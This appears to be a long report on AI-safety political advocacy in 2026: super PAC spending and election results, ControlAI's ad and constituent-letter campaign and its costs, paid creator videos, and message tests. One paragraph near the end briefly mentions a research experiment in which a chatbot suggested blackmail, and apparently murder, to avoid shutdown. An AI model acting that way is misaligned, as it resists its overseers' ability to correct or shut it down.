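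The Alliance is better described as an ally of AI safety groups than as one itself. It wants liability for AI companies and protection for children, workers and creators, and it opposes federal efforts to override state laws. These aims overlap with FLI's, and the Institute for Family Studies reported sympathetically on the New Orleans meeting that led to FLI's Pro-Human AI Declaration. But the Alliance's launch statement focuses on families and accountability rather than loss of control over advanced AI.

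Its ad in Kansas is hard to reconcile even with those aims. The ad promoted AI and warned that politicians such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would try to regulate it "for their benefit". Leading the Future could have run a similar ad. The Alliance may have meant that conservatives should write the rules before the left does, and it may have praised AI to get Republicans to listen, but a viewer would more likely have concluded that regulation was a left-wing plot. Only seven months earlier, the Alliance had said that conservative voters demanded strong guardrails.

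Meanwhile, Tomorrow Together, a Democratic PAC that also favours AI regulation, put $2.5 million into ads against Marshall and Senator Jon Husted of Ohio (Gold, 2026, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*). Both senators lost. Any effects the two groups' ads had on the vote in Kansas would have partly cancelled out.

### What happened in the races

The table covers decided races in which groups favouring AI rules spent money. It combines Transformer's figures from federal filings with White's tally. The Public First entries cover only its two party committees.

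| Race | Spending by groups for or against candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12, Democratic primary | Public First: $15.0 million for Alex Bores. Leading the Future: $8.2 million against him | Bores lost |
| North Carolina 4, Democratic primary | Public First: $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won |
| Florida 25 | Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R), $740,000 against Daniel Franzese (R). Leading the Future: over $300,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | Moskowitz beat Singer |
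| Alabama 2 | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Marques lost |
| Colorado 8 | Public First: $599,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Pennsylvania 7 | Public First: $263,000 for Bob Brooks (D) | Brooks won |
| North Carolina 1 | Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout (R). Leading the Future: $509,000 for her | Buckhout lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |
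| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Hinson lost |
| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R). Tomorrow Together: part of $2.5 million against him | Marshall lost |

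Democrats won every general election in the table in which a Democrat was the main contender. Ricketts, the one Republican who survived, mainly faced an independent. Voters turned against Republicans nationally in November 2026, and Democrats won even in places like South Carolina. The Alliance for a Better Future lost all four of its races, but its ads did not necessarily fail, because it had backed four Republicans in a bad year for the party. The same swing could equally explain Public First's success in Colorado. The small sums spent in Iowa and Kansas could hardly have decided a Senate election in any year.

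Ads are more likely to have decided Foushee's primary. Jobs and Democracy PAC reported spending about $1.6 million to support her in five days in late February, including $1 million on a single item. Foushee, a sitting member of Congress who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, faced a challenger from the left, Nida Allam. NDTV Profit describes her March victory as narrow, while Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler write in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that she "sailed" to it. If the race was close, that much late spending could well have made the difference, but if she won easily, she would probably have won without it.

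The national swing can't explain why Jimmy Gomez lost either, since he was a Democratic incumbent in California. Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against him and $300,000 for Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported that the group had promised to target members of both parties in competitive districts. It also spent over $1 million against Aaron Flint, a Montana Republican backed by American Mission, who also lost. Guardrails Alliance is newer and more hostile to the industry than Public First, whose donors include many people who build AI. It describes itself as a group of workers and activists, so it is probably another ally rather than a safety group in the strict sense.

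Public First also gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. He and Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, both won seats in the House. These may be the group's most valuable results of the year, because few members of Congress have experience writing AI bills. Rutinel had made his work on AI central to his campaign. Public First can't claim sole credit for his win, since a super PAC with money from the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen had spent $977,000 supporting him in the primary.

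Voters elected ten of the 17 candidates whom Public First backed, by NDTV Profit's count, and 41 of Leading the Future's 48, with two races uncalled at the time. Leading the Future's win rate was higher partly because it put a lot of its money into safe seats, where its candidates would have won anyway. It did badly when it took bigger risks. Its largest bet in a competitive general election was on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, a Republican in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Estimates of Leading the Future's spending on Graham range from $4.1 million to the $5.2 million given in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*.

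Public First's record looks worse when measured by dollars spent. Its two party committees spent about $16.8 million, nearly two-thirds of their independent expenditures, on Bores, Marques and Singer, and most of that was for Bores. Excluding Bores, the network spent about $11 million across some fifteen candidates, too little to be expected to change Congress much.

By the autumn, candidates were talking about AI far more openly than the super PACs had in the spring. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) found ads about technology companies or AI in 136 races for Congress and governor, with spending of about $60 million by some estimates. It had found only two ads mentioning Big Tech from Democrats and their allies between 2020 and 2024. Most of the new ads tied the industry to the cost of living, data centres or corruption, though a few warned of AI's dangers. The project argues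 that campaigns test messages before spending so much on them, so more than 130 Democratic campaigns must have found that this one worked. The ads are some evidence that the message works, but campaigns also copy each other, and the project wants Democrats to keep running against the industry.

Candidates could also use the AI industry's spending against the opponents it was meant to help. One of the ads the project collected attacked Buckhout for having an AI super PAC's support. Such an ad may worry other politicians more than an ad from Public First would, because it suggests that accepting the industry's help can lose them votes. Leading the Future also could not rely on the candidates it supported to back its donors' positions. It spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican who became governor-elect of Florida, and he then supported state AI rules that its donors opposed.

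## Online ads and sponsored videos that ask people to write to lawmakers

An online ad can link to a page that does most of the work of finding a lawmaker's address and writing a letter, which television viewers have to do themselves. The advertiser can also ask the same person to write again a month later. ControlAI, which sent a video truck around Parliament Square in 2023, has since tried to generate a large, steady flow of such letters.

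### From an ad to a lawmaker's inbox

ControlAI tries to bring people to its campaign page through ads, social media posts and videos by creators it works with. Visitors to the page choose where they live and whether to email, post a letter or phone, which takes one to three minutes, according to ControlAI's *How You Can Help*. American visitors urge lawmakers to support legislation prohibiting the development of superintelligence, according to ControlAI's page on its US work. The group then emails its mailing list to ask for more messages. Supporters who want to do more can sign up for MicroCommit, which gives them a five-minute task each week, or join a local Citizens Chapter.

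For most of ControlAI's campaign, there was no bill to ban superintelligence for its supporters to back. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and the British MP Alex Sobel each put one forward, so supporters can now ask lawmakers to back a specific bill, as SB 1047's supporters could. ControlAI helped with both texts. TIME reported that it wrote the British bill but only consulted on the American one, and a hostile blogger, Ji (2026), later had to correct the headline *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London* as a result.

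In the spring of 2026, Miotti and colleagues put ControlAI's reach at about 200 million impressions, paid and unpaid together. Its mailing list had 180,000 subscribers. About 30,000 people had sent their lawmakers more than 200,000 messages, and some 2,000 had agreed to do small weekly tasks. When ControlAI emails the list to ask for messages, around 2% of subscribers, or about 3,600 people, respond.

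That works out to one subscriber for every 1,100 impressions and one letter-writer for every 6,700. The rates per person are higher, because many people saw several ads or videos. But ControlAI has no count of the individual people it reached, and it is unclear how many subscribers came from paid ads.

*ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026) counted more than 160,000 messages from more than 30,000 people by January. A few months later, the number of messages had risen by about 40,000, but the number of senders was still about 30,000. These figures are rounded, but most of the new messages seem to have come from people who had written before. (The 50,000 messages on the group's About Us page are probably an older count.) The average sender had written nearly seven messages. An American has two senators and a representative, so one visit to the letter-writing page could produce three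 messages, and seven might mean two or three visits. Mailing lists are meant to prompt repeat letters, though a lawmaker would be more impressed if the same number of letters came from different constituents.

The Center for AI Safety has a similar tool, *Take Action on AI*, which finds a visitor's state and federal representatives and helps the visitor write to them in two steps. The center uses it to call for AI regulation in general, which suits state lawmakers better than a demand for a worldwide ban would.

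### What $50 million would buy

About $16 million of the $50 million a year that Miotti and colleagues wanted from donors would pay for ad space. They put the average price of a thousand YouTube impressions at $9, with a range of $3 to $23 depending on the ad and the campaign. The table shows how many impressions $16 million would buy at each price. It also shows how many ads each person would see if ControlAI spread them evenly over all of the roughly 267 million American adults, or showed them only to a tenth or a twentieth of those adults.

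| CPM | Impressions | Ads seen by each adult | If shown to 10% of adults | If shown to 5% of adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $23 | 0.7 billion | 2.6 | 26 | 52 |
| $9 | 1.8 billion | 6.7 | 67 | 133 |
| $3 | 5.3 billion | 20 | 200 | 400 |

Miotti and colleagues cautiously assume a total of 800 million impressions. That is about three per adult, or 30 each if the ads reached only a tenth of the population. The figures in the table are based on ControlAI spending the whole $16 million on reaching Americans. In a footnote, Miotti and colleagues assume that 60% of ad spending would go to the US, but they don't make clear whether the $16 million is that share or the total. If it is the total, every figure in the table falls by 40%, and the average adult would see fewer than two ads a year at the highest price.

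The price will probably rise with spending, because an advertiser can buy the cheapest and most receptive viewers first and then has to pay more for the rest. Miotti and colleagues account for this at budgets of $500 million or more. In their worst case, thirty times the ad spending buys only four times the impressions, so each impression costs seven and a half times as much. They think ten to fifteen times the impressions is more likely, which would double or triple the price. At $50 million, they rely on the range of YouTube prices instead. They would also hire about six marketers to test ads in two-week cycles, compared with three months for less ambitious teams, and better ads could offset some of the rise in price.

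ControlAI expects people to need to see each of its main messages at least seven to ten times to remember it. At $9, ads spread over the whole country would fall just short of this for one message, and ControlAI has several, so it would have to show its ads to fewer people. If it targeted a tenth of adults, each would see 26 ads even at $23, enough to show three messages eight or nine times each.

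The seven-to-ten rule comes from marketing, where researchers mostly study product ads. Miotti and colleagues also believe that repeating an ad still helps after dozens of showings, though they admit that no academic research supports this. They argue that their message is newer and more complicated than a product ad, and that they want people to bring it up in conversation, which takes more than remembering a brand. They may be right, but people could also tire of an ad about human extinction by the sixtieth time they see it.

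The plan also calls for two million supporters within a year. At the present ratio of 180,000 subscribers to 200 million impressions, two billion impressions would bring in 1.8 million subscribers, so the forecast implies that ads will keep recruiting people at about the same rate. That is hard to combine with showing the same ads repeatedly to a small group. If all the supporters were American and the ads went to every adult, about one in 130 would have to sign up. If the ads went to a tenth of adults, it would be one in 13, and if they went to a twentieth, one in seven. Very few ad campaigns get one in seven viewers to act. ControlAI needs to repeat its ads so that people remember the message, and it needs a broad audience to recruit two million supporters, but $16 million probably won't pay for both.

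If it found two million supporters, a 2% action rate would produce 40,000 letter-writers per email. Spread evenly across the 435 House districts, that is about 92 per district, enough for most congressional offices to notice. The rate will probably fall, because the people who joined early are likely to be the most worried. Miotti and colleagues assume only that the rate won't fall tenfold. If it did, two million supporters would produce 4,000 letter-writers, or about nine per district, which is hardly more than the present list produces. This is one reason they propose targeting a few states, such as swing states, where even a modest number of letters might reach an election campaign.

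### The chance of a ban

Miotti and colleagues estimated that a budget of $50 million a year would give ControlAI about a 10% chance of achieving an international ban on superintelligence, and that $500 million would raise this to about 30%. They wrote in a footnote that the probabilities come "mostly" from gut feeling. Some readers objected strongly, especially because the original title had featured the 10% figure. One complained that Miotti and colleagues hadn't explained why the larger budget would bring a 30% chance rather than 3% or 0.3%. Another said that a charity without a forecasting record should describe its plans to donors and leave out the odds.

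The authors changed the title but defended the estimate. Two of them had guessed separately, and both arrived at about 10% and 30%. One had first considered the campaign's chance of getting past each major barrier, given that it had got past the earlier ones. This author did not multiply those chances, because anyone can make the product as small as they like by thinking of more barriers. The authors also argued that public opinion is too chaotic to model, so any estimate would ultimately rest on guesses.

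The agreement between the two guesses is weak evidence, since the two colleagues work on the same campaign, know the same facts and hope for the same outcome. The six barriers they list are more informative. For example, the campaign must keep a good internal culture while growing very fast, superintelligence must become one of the ten most important issues in the US and two or three other big countries, and the major powers must either join a ban or be unable to defy it. If the chance of clearing each barrier is 68%, the chance of clearing all six is about 10%, but at 50% each it is less than 2%. Few people could say with confidence which figure is closer. Still, a donor who thinks a ban would prevent human extinction might give money at either figure, so the dispute matters more for ControlAI's credibility than for the donor's decision.

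The authors think $50 million could be enough because they expect few people to side with extinction, whereas campaigns over abortion, which cost roughly $400 million in 2024, had large groups on both sides. But opponents of a ban can argue that superintelligence wouldn't cause extinction, or that China will build it anyway, and AI companies can afford to repeat both arguments on television.

A more worrying objection is that the campaign might alarm politicians and still make things worse. One reader pointed out that warnings about AI had helped inspire the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and thought politicians who learned how powerful AI could be would try to get it first. The reply was that entrepreneurs start companies and researchers do research whatever they are told, while democratic governments spread decisions over many people and should therefore be more cautious. But governments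 built nuclear weapons knowing the danger. The reply works best if lawmakers understand that nobody could control a superintelligence, because they would then see no advantage in racing to build something that would kill whoever built it. But a lawmaker who reads a short email from a constituent may remember only that AI is powerful.

### Paying people who already have an audience

The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total from the start of 2025 to the spring of 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a reprint of a Washington Post report. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million views, and an episode of Hank Green's science channel, SciShow, that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. ControlAI counted 14 videos with creators by early 2026, some paid and some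 unpaid. Even if all of them had done as well as SciShow's, they would have had about 25 million views, an eighth of the 200 million impressions. So most of ControlAI's reach must come from ads and short posts.

But a view is worth far more than an impression, because someone who watches a whole episode hears the argument from a presenter they already trust, while people may skip an ad after five seconds. At $9 per thousand, 1.8 million ad impressions would cost about $16,000. ControlAI hasn't said what it paid SciShow, but several times that amount could still have been a bargain.

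The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also pays creators, through a fund it started in 2025 called the *Digital Media Accelerator*. FLI invites people who already have a following to propose YouTube explainers, a TikTok account with daily AI news or a newsletter, and prefers those who would make AI safety a regular subject. It had paid for 30 projects by the spring of 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. A full year of spending at that rate would average $40,000 for each of the 30 projects.

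Some schemes train creators as well as paying them. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and required 60% of their work in that time to be about AI's effects on society. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* announced a paid, full-time, three-month programme for twenty people. Another group sought money on Manifund, a site where projects ask for donations, to pay creators with 10,000 to 100,000 followers on YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Twitter. It listed the Center for AI Safety and ControlAI among the partners whose topics it distributed. It had identified more than 100 possible creators but couldn't afford to pay them market rates.

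These schemes can reach people who would never watch a channel about AI safety. One Frame fellow, Janet Oganah, posts on TikTok as JatGPT. Her audience is about 70% women and includes many viewers in the African diaspora. She mostly discusses AI and work, which the fellowship's 60% rule allowed. ControlAI's own staff are supposed to talk only about extinction, and Miotti and colleagues write that they count time spent promoting a subject like job losses as a failure. An advocacy group that pays creators for their audiences must usually let them choose subjects those audiences care about, so ControlAI may find fewer suitable partners than FLI.

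Mox claims that each dollar spent on AI safety videos yields about 120 minutes of viewing. At $9 per thousand impressions, a dollar spent on ads buys only 111 impressions, or about nine minutes of viewing if everyone skips after five seconds. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* replied to a ranking of AI safety channels that multiplied watch time by the quality of the audience, the fidelity of the message, and how well the message fitted the cause. It found those quality factors useful, but argued that viewing minutes are the wrong thing to count if the aim is to get people to act.

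The objection is especially strong for ControlAI because it wants viewers to write to lawmakers. A million people could watch the SciShow episode without writing, while a much smaller channel with devoted viewers might produce more messages. ControlAI could measure this by giving each creator a different link to the campaign page and counting the messages sent through each. It may well do so privately, but it has not said how many messages followed either of its two big videos.

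### Who paid for the video

YouTube requires creators to declare paid promotion and briefly labels the videos that contain it. Viewers can see from the label that somebody paid, but they have to learn who from the creator. US endorsement rules mainly concern people who sell products, and it is less clear how far they cover someone paid to talk about a policy. Some creators say who pays them anyway. Woodhouse begins *Guess Who Doesn’t Think Human Extinction is Sci Fi?* by telling readers that he works for The Midas Project, an AI industry watchdog, and that his job is to make YouTube videos.

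The German physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who has a popular science channel, said in September 2026 that a lobbying group had offered her a large fee to warn viewers that AI would destroy humanity. According to Huxiu's Chinese article *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is making us anxious about AI?", 2026), the group would not identify its funders and had already written the script, including which papers she should cite and how frightened she should look. She refused. There is no public evidence of who made the offer, so it can't be attributed to ControlAI or FLI. She also said that both sides buy opinions and that most of these deals stay hidden, but one offer doesn't establish how common they are.

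Huxiu also criticises FLI's Protect What's Human campaign, which ran the television ads about farmers and first dates. A public relations firm, People First, recruits builders, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans to make posts for the campaign, and Huxiu's writer objects that viewers assume these people are speaking for themselves. A teacher's paid post looks like any other post unless she mentions the money, whereas viewers recognise a television ad even when it features ordinary-looking people. The recruits may still believe everything they say. The AI industry's supporters also use paid posts. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found more than 80 influencers who had probably taken money for mostly undisclosed posts that largely favoured AI companies.

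Hank Green was open about ControlAI's sponsorship of SciShow, but critics objected to his AI videos in general. A blogger at fromjason.xyz accused him of promoting Eliezer Yudkowsky's book and then repeating the arguments that Sam Altman and other executives make to Congress. The blogger argued that talk of extinction helps large AI companies get rules that would eliminate open-source rivals. Green said in a statement to The Washington Post that he wanted viewers to hear a variety of opinions, and pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel, including some with critics of AI hype.

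The blogger's suspicion makes some sense for licensing schemes that only a rich company could satisfy. It doesn't fit ControlAI's demand well, since a ban on superintelligence would stop OpenAI from building what it most wants to build. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, denied that safety advocates raise the alarm to help the companies. But he thought many advocates were too close to the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would seriously hurt them.

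Green also said that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", so the presenter ControlAI had paid to explain the subject doubted its central claim. The sponsorship could still make sense, because sceptical viewers may trust a sceptical host, and ControlAI's first aim is for people to hear of the danger at all. But a sponsor can't count on such a presenter to keep talking about extinction after the payment ends.

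Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, objects to the money on both sides. She told the Post that it had polarised the field, so policymakers now treat AI safety as something to embrace or resist. She said AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

### Constituents' emails in Britain

The best evidence on whether the messages work comes from the UK. lgonza (2026) and a co-author compared ControlAI's recruitment of British parliamentarians with eight other campaigns. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some of ControlAI's staff founded. They disclose this conflict of interest and that ControlAI could comment on a draft. They conclude that giving ControlAI more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction risk, but their ties to the group mean this praise calls for caution. Their estimate of what the emails achieved is easier to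 believe because it is so modest.

By May 2026, British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians. The study estimates that these emails directly won over five to ten of the 125 parliamentarians who had signed ControlAI's statement, or one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, a page that asks visitors to write to lawmakers, tells them that lawmakers support the campaign "in part" because of thousands of messages from people like them. This is true, but by the study's estimate the emails directly account for only 4% to 8% of the signatures.

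lgonza and the co-author give most of the credit to face-to-face or online briefings. About three members of staff, who started without a single contact in Parliament, held more than 160 meetings, and 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after being briefed. By that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so parliamentarians must have signed without a meeting or before it began. Some may have answered an email from ControlAI's staff or followed a colleague, but the study doesn't explain most of them.

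It also doesn't explain how it arrived at five to ten, and some of its data came from ControlAI's staff. The emails may have had a larger effect, since an MP who has received thirty of them is more likely to agree to a briefing, and the study would then credit the briefing. The effect may also have been smaller, if some of the five to ten would have signed anyway. Many of the signatories were also beyond the reach of constituents' letters. Nearly half of the 93 signatories at Westminster sit in the House of Lords, whose members have no constituents, and another 32 signatories belong to the devolved legislatures.

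The Big Ask, one of the comparison campaigns, suggests that letters can matter a great deal if there are enough of them. Friends of the Earth launched it in 2005 to campaign for a climate law. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a motion in support, and the government announced a climate bill within 18 months. ControlAI's British supporters have sent about one email for every 20 people who wrote for the Big Ask. But Friends of the Earth had help from more than 100 other organisations and a cause that voters already knew, and signing a motion is an easy step for an MP. In its statement, ControlAI asks for somewhat more, calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems but not a ban.

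About a quarter of ControlAI's subscribers live in Britain, but they have sent only about a twentieth of its messages. Nearly all the rest went to American lawmakers. Some of the difference is because Americans can write to three members of Congress at once. The British emails also became common only in the second half of 2025. ControlAI has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and their staff, but there is no comparable estimate of how many of them the emails persuaded.

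## How campaigners chose their messages, and what tests found

ControlAI tells politicians and the public that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and leaves other worries about AI to other groups. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also wants to prohibit superintelligence, but its television ads focused on farmers, carpenters and children. The two groups disagree about which message will get more people to act, and about what those people will then ask for. Researchers can test how many people a message persuades by randomly assigning people to see different messages. Extinction messages ranked last in the tests that directly compared them with messages about more immediate harms.

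### The case for talking only about extinction

People ask for laws against the thing that worries them. A worker who expects to lose her job wants retraining or a tax on automation, and a parent moved by FLI's ads might want only a law on chatbots. Legislators can grant both requests and then feel that they have dealt with AI. A campaign about nearer harms could therefore win and still produce policy far too weak to prevent extinction, which is the best reason for ControlAI's rule. By contrast, someone who accepts that superintelligence would probably kill everyone hardly needs persuading that governments should stop it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that people in AI safety have long worried that ordinary concerns would push extinction out of legislation altogether.

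The argument may also do badly in surveys because it is unfamiliar. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there was a "massive awareness gap" with the public. If he is right, many people in message tests are hearing about the danger for the first time, and one paragraph is too little to introduce it well. British politicians had longer to think about the argument, and nearly half of those ControlAI briefed later signed its statement.

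Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the research group Palisade Research, recommends being blunt. Technical terms meant nothing to the strangers he met in bars and airports, but when he said "I think we might all die", they wanted to hear more. But Ladish could answer their questions, which an ad can't do, and showing interest in a conversation is much easier than writing to Congress.

Dean Ball, who opposed SB 1047, had a different reason for wanting safety groups to keep to their own subject. After the veto, the podcast host Rob Wiblin asked him whether people worried about extinction should back a larger bill that also addressed the concerns of unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation. Ball's answer, reprinted by Astral Codex Ten, called this an "unholy alliance" and warned that it would turn AI safety into a general movement against AI. He suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller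 parts, such as transparency rules and whistleblower protections. In that case the narrower approach did produce a law, SB 53, which contains both but is much weaker than SB 1047.

### The case for starting with nearer harms

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a technology entrepreneur, argues that a campaign seeking public pressure has to move people to act, which an accurate warning may fail to do. The author accepts that extinction risk is real and that ControlAI was right to raise it with parliamentarians, but thinks a campaign aimed at the public should begin with harms that people can already see.

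The post responds to the worry about weak policy by arguing that laws expand over time. It cites Molly Russell, a British girl whose death a coroner attributed partly to what she had seen online. Coverage of her death began with children and social media, but it helped produce the Online Safety Act, which gave a regulator broad powers over internet platforms. Ministers have kept adding to the act, and it now covers AI chatbots. In the same way, a law on AI companions might create safety tests, incident reports and an independent regulator, which legislators could later extend to frontier models. The parents who had campaigned for the law would still be there to defend it when the industry tried to weaken it.

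The Online Safety Act shows that a law can expand within roughly the same subject. Going from a rule about companion chatbots to a ban on superintelligence is a much bigger step, and the author admits that nobody has proved a campaign can do it. California's and New York's frontier laws don't help the argument much, because legislators wrote them to deal with catastrophes from the start.

Nearer harms may still be a good way to introduce the subject, because someone who asks why a company can replace her without her consent is already asking who controls AI. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that jobs and similar problems are what people feel now, but that "it doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films.

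### Belief, support and action

People often confuse three different effects of a message. It can change people's beliefs (about the chance of extinction, for example), increase their support for a policy, or get them to act by signing a petition, writing to a lawmaker or changing their vote. A campaign can achieve the first two without getting anyone to write to a lawmaker.

Two years ago, fairly few people in Britain saw AI as a likely cause of human extinction. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2024) asked British adults to name, without prompting, the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next hundred years. About 9% named AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% for pandemics. More people might name AI now, after the incidents of 2026.

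*Beliefs about the end of humanity*, a set of five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, suggests why extinction is hard to campaign on. Participants already agreed that extinction would be terrible and thought society should spend far more on preventing it, whatever the cause. But they doubted it would happen, and the median American put the chance this century at only 5%. This supports rcc's complaint that MIRI's cinema film never explained the danger.

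Support for regulation is much more common. In *UK Compass*, a British survey from December 2025, 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and 10% had confidence in voluntary industry guidelines. Concern about AI is also widespread. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that seven in ten people in the UK worry about AI's economic effects, and that one in five think AI will cause civil unrest.

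Yet few people had protested. Britain's biggest AI protest up to then, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people at its peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. It brought together people worried about extinction and people worried about more immediate harms, so the extinction message alone does not explain the low turnout.

### Early tests and rankings

The Campaign for AI Safety began testing messages in 2023. Its founder, Nik Samoylov, compared billboard designs and invited supporters to submit arguments for a moratorium. He hoped to turn the results into a handbook. Samoylov reported that "God-like AI", a phrase campaigners were using for superintelligence, did not resonate well, especially with older people. He then tested alternatives.

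That was a useful warning, but it concerned people's reactions to a phrase, not their beliefs, support or actions. Someone can find "God-like AI" ridiculous and still become more worried, or like a gentler phrase and forget it by the next day.

The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing professionals who now work on AI safety, surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries about their concerns. Respondents ranked existential risk lowest, below job losses and damage to human relationships. According to the LessWrong post, concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, even though campaigners were talking about extinction more. Their messages did not necessarily cause the fall, since many people also started using chatbots in those years and may have found them less frightening than they expected.

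A ranking also doesn't show how many people would act. Extinction could rank last and still worry a third of the population, which would be more than enough people for a campaign that could get 1% of them to write a letter.

### Two experiments that put extinction last

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach and colleagues, some of them from Seismic, tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that existential risk did poorly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and find it hard to connect extinction with their own lives.

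Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a larger trial in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. It tested eleven arguments, including ones about environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction. The researchers assigned the arguments at random, so that differences in the results would come from the arguments and not the readers. They also preregistered the trial, which means they recorded their plans beforehand so that they could not pick the measure with the most striking result.

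The main outcome was an index of willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14, the lowest score. The index must be relative, with the best argument set at 100, because environmental harms can't have made every reader willing to act. A score of 14 therefore doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act, or that extinction is one-seventh as persuasive as the environment. A small difference in willingness could produce the 86-point gap, depending on what the researchers counted as zero.

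Social Change Lab's article in Waging Nonviolence, *The data center fight is going global* (2026), ranks the arguments but gives no effect sizes. If each person read one argument, there were about 315 people per argument. With groups that small, the petition-signing rates for two arguments would need to differ by about seven percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The middle of the ranking is therefore less certain than the top and bottom.

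More than a quarter of the trial's participants, at least 867 people, signed a petition for AI regulation. This is better evidence than asking people what they might do, though signing a petition at the end of an online survey takes very little effort. The figure covers everyone in the trial, so it doesn't show how many signed after reading about extinction.

Social Change Lab also found that anger was more closely associated with action than fear or anxiety was. The researchers randomly assigned what people read, but not how they felt about it. People who were already politically active may be quicker to get angry, so an ad that makes its viewers angrier won't necessarily make them act.

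The Climate Emergency Fund is one of the organisation's funders, according to *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the organisation's appeal on Manifund for money to do this research. The fund has since moved more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI, so it would welcome the finding that environmental arguments work best. Preregistration makes deliberate bias less likely, but the researchers still wrote the eleven arguments, and some may have been better written than others.

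Messages about extinction did worst in both experiments, but the best-performing message differed. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about jobs were near the top, while Social Change Lab found that they ranked well below those about the environment, even though people mention job losses unprompted more than any other harm. A campaign that can afford it should therefore test its own ads on the people it wants to reach.

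### What data centres and PauseAI add

Environmental arguments also seem to work outside surveys. Seattle residents sent more than 96,000 emails to the city council before it adopted a moratorium on data centres. ControlAI's supporters had sent a little over twice as many messages to lawmakers in two countries over its whole campaign. But a data centre needs planning permission from officials whom residents can name and vote out. Messages about extinction may score badly partly because people can't see what they could do about it.

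This success may not help a group that wants to ban superintelligence, because residents who object to the noise and the electricity bills have won even if the company builds its data centre in the next state and AI development continues. But if enough places refused, developers would have less computing power to train models. Of the nearer harms, data centres may therefore lead to the policies most likely to slow frontier AI, even if residents don't intend that.

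Warnings of extinction can also move people when the news supports them. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that superintelligent AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". That week 681 people signed up to volunteer for PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause. Weekly sign-ups had been about 50 before the Hugging Face attack and about 100 after it. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reported these figures, which came from PauseAI.

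Volunteering takes more commitment than signing a petition in a survey. PauseAI also organised protests in three cities that week, which may explain some of the increase, and 681 people is a small number. But Social Change Lab ran its trial six months before the resignation, and messages about extinction might score higher now. Participants' answers shifted with the news during the trial, as anger about child safety rose when users of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, were making sexual images of real people.

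### Telling the story differently

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a summary of a study of stories about AI risk, reports that the most compelling story described an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. That story was hypothetical, while the others came from real news reports. People generally care more about one person they can picture than about a large number, so messages about extinction, which would kill eight billion people, are at a disadvantage. An advertiser could follow the study's advice by showing one family in a disaster. But a nerve agent attack falls far short of extinction, and viewers might conclude that the solution is better chemical security.

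The YouTuber Drew Spartz found that wording mattered too. He made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. It flopped at first, but reached 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found in the research paper. Views don't measure persuasion, and a campaign that chose all its titles this way could soon lose credibility.

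FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises communicators to avoid stories of inevitable harm and to show people how AI could be designed for the public good. ControlAI can follow the first recommendation, since it tells people that a ban would prevent extinction, but it would probably have to change its message to follow the second.

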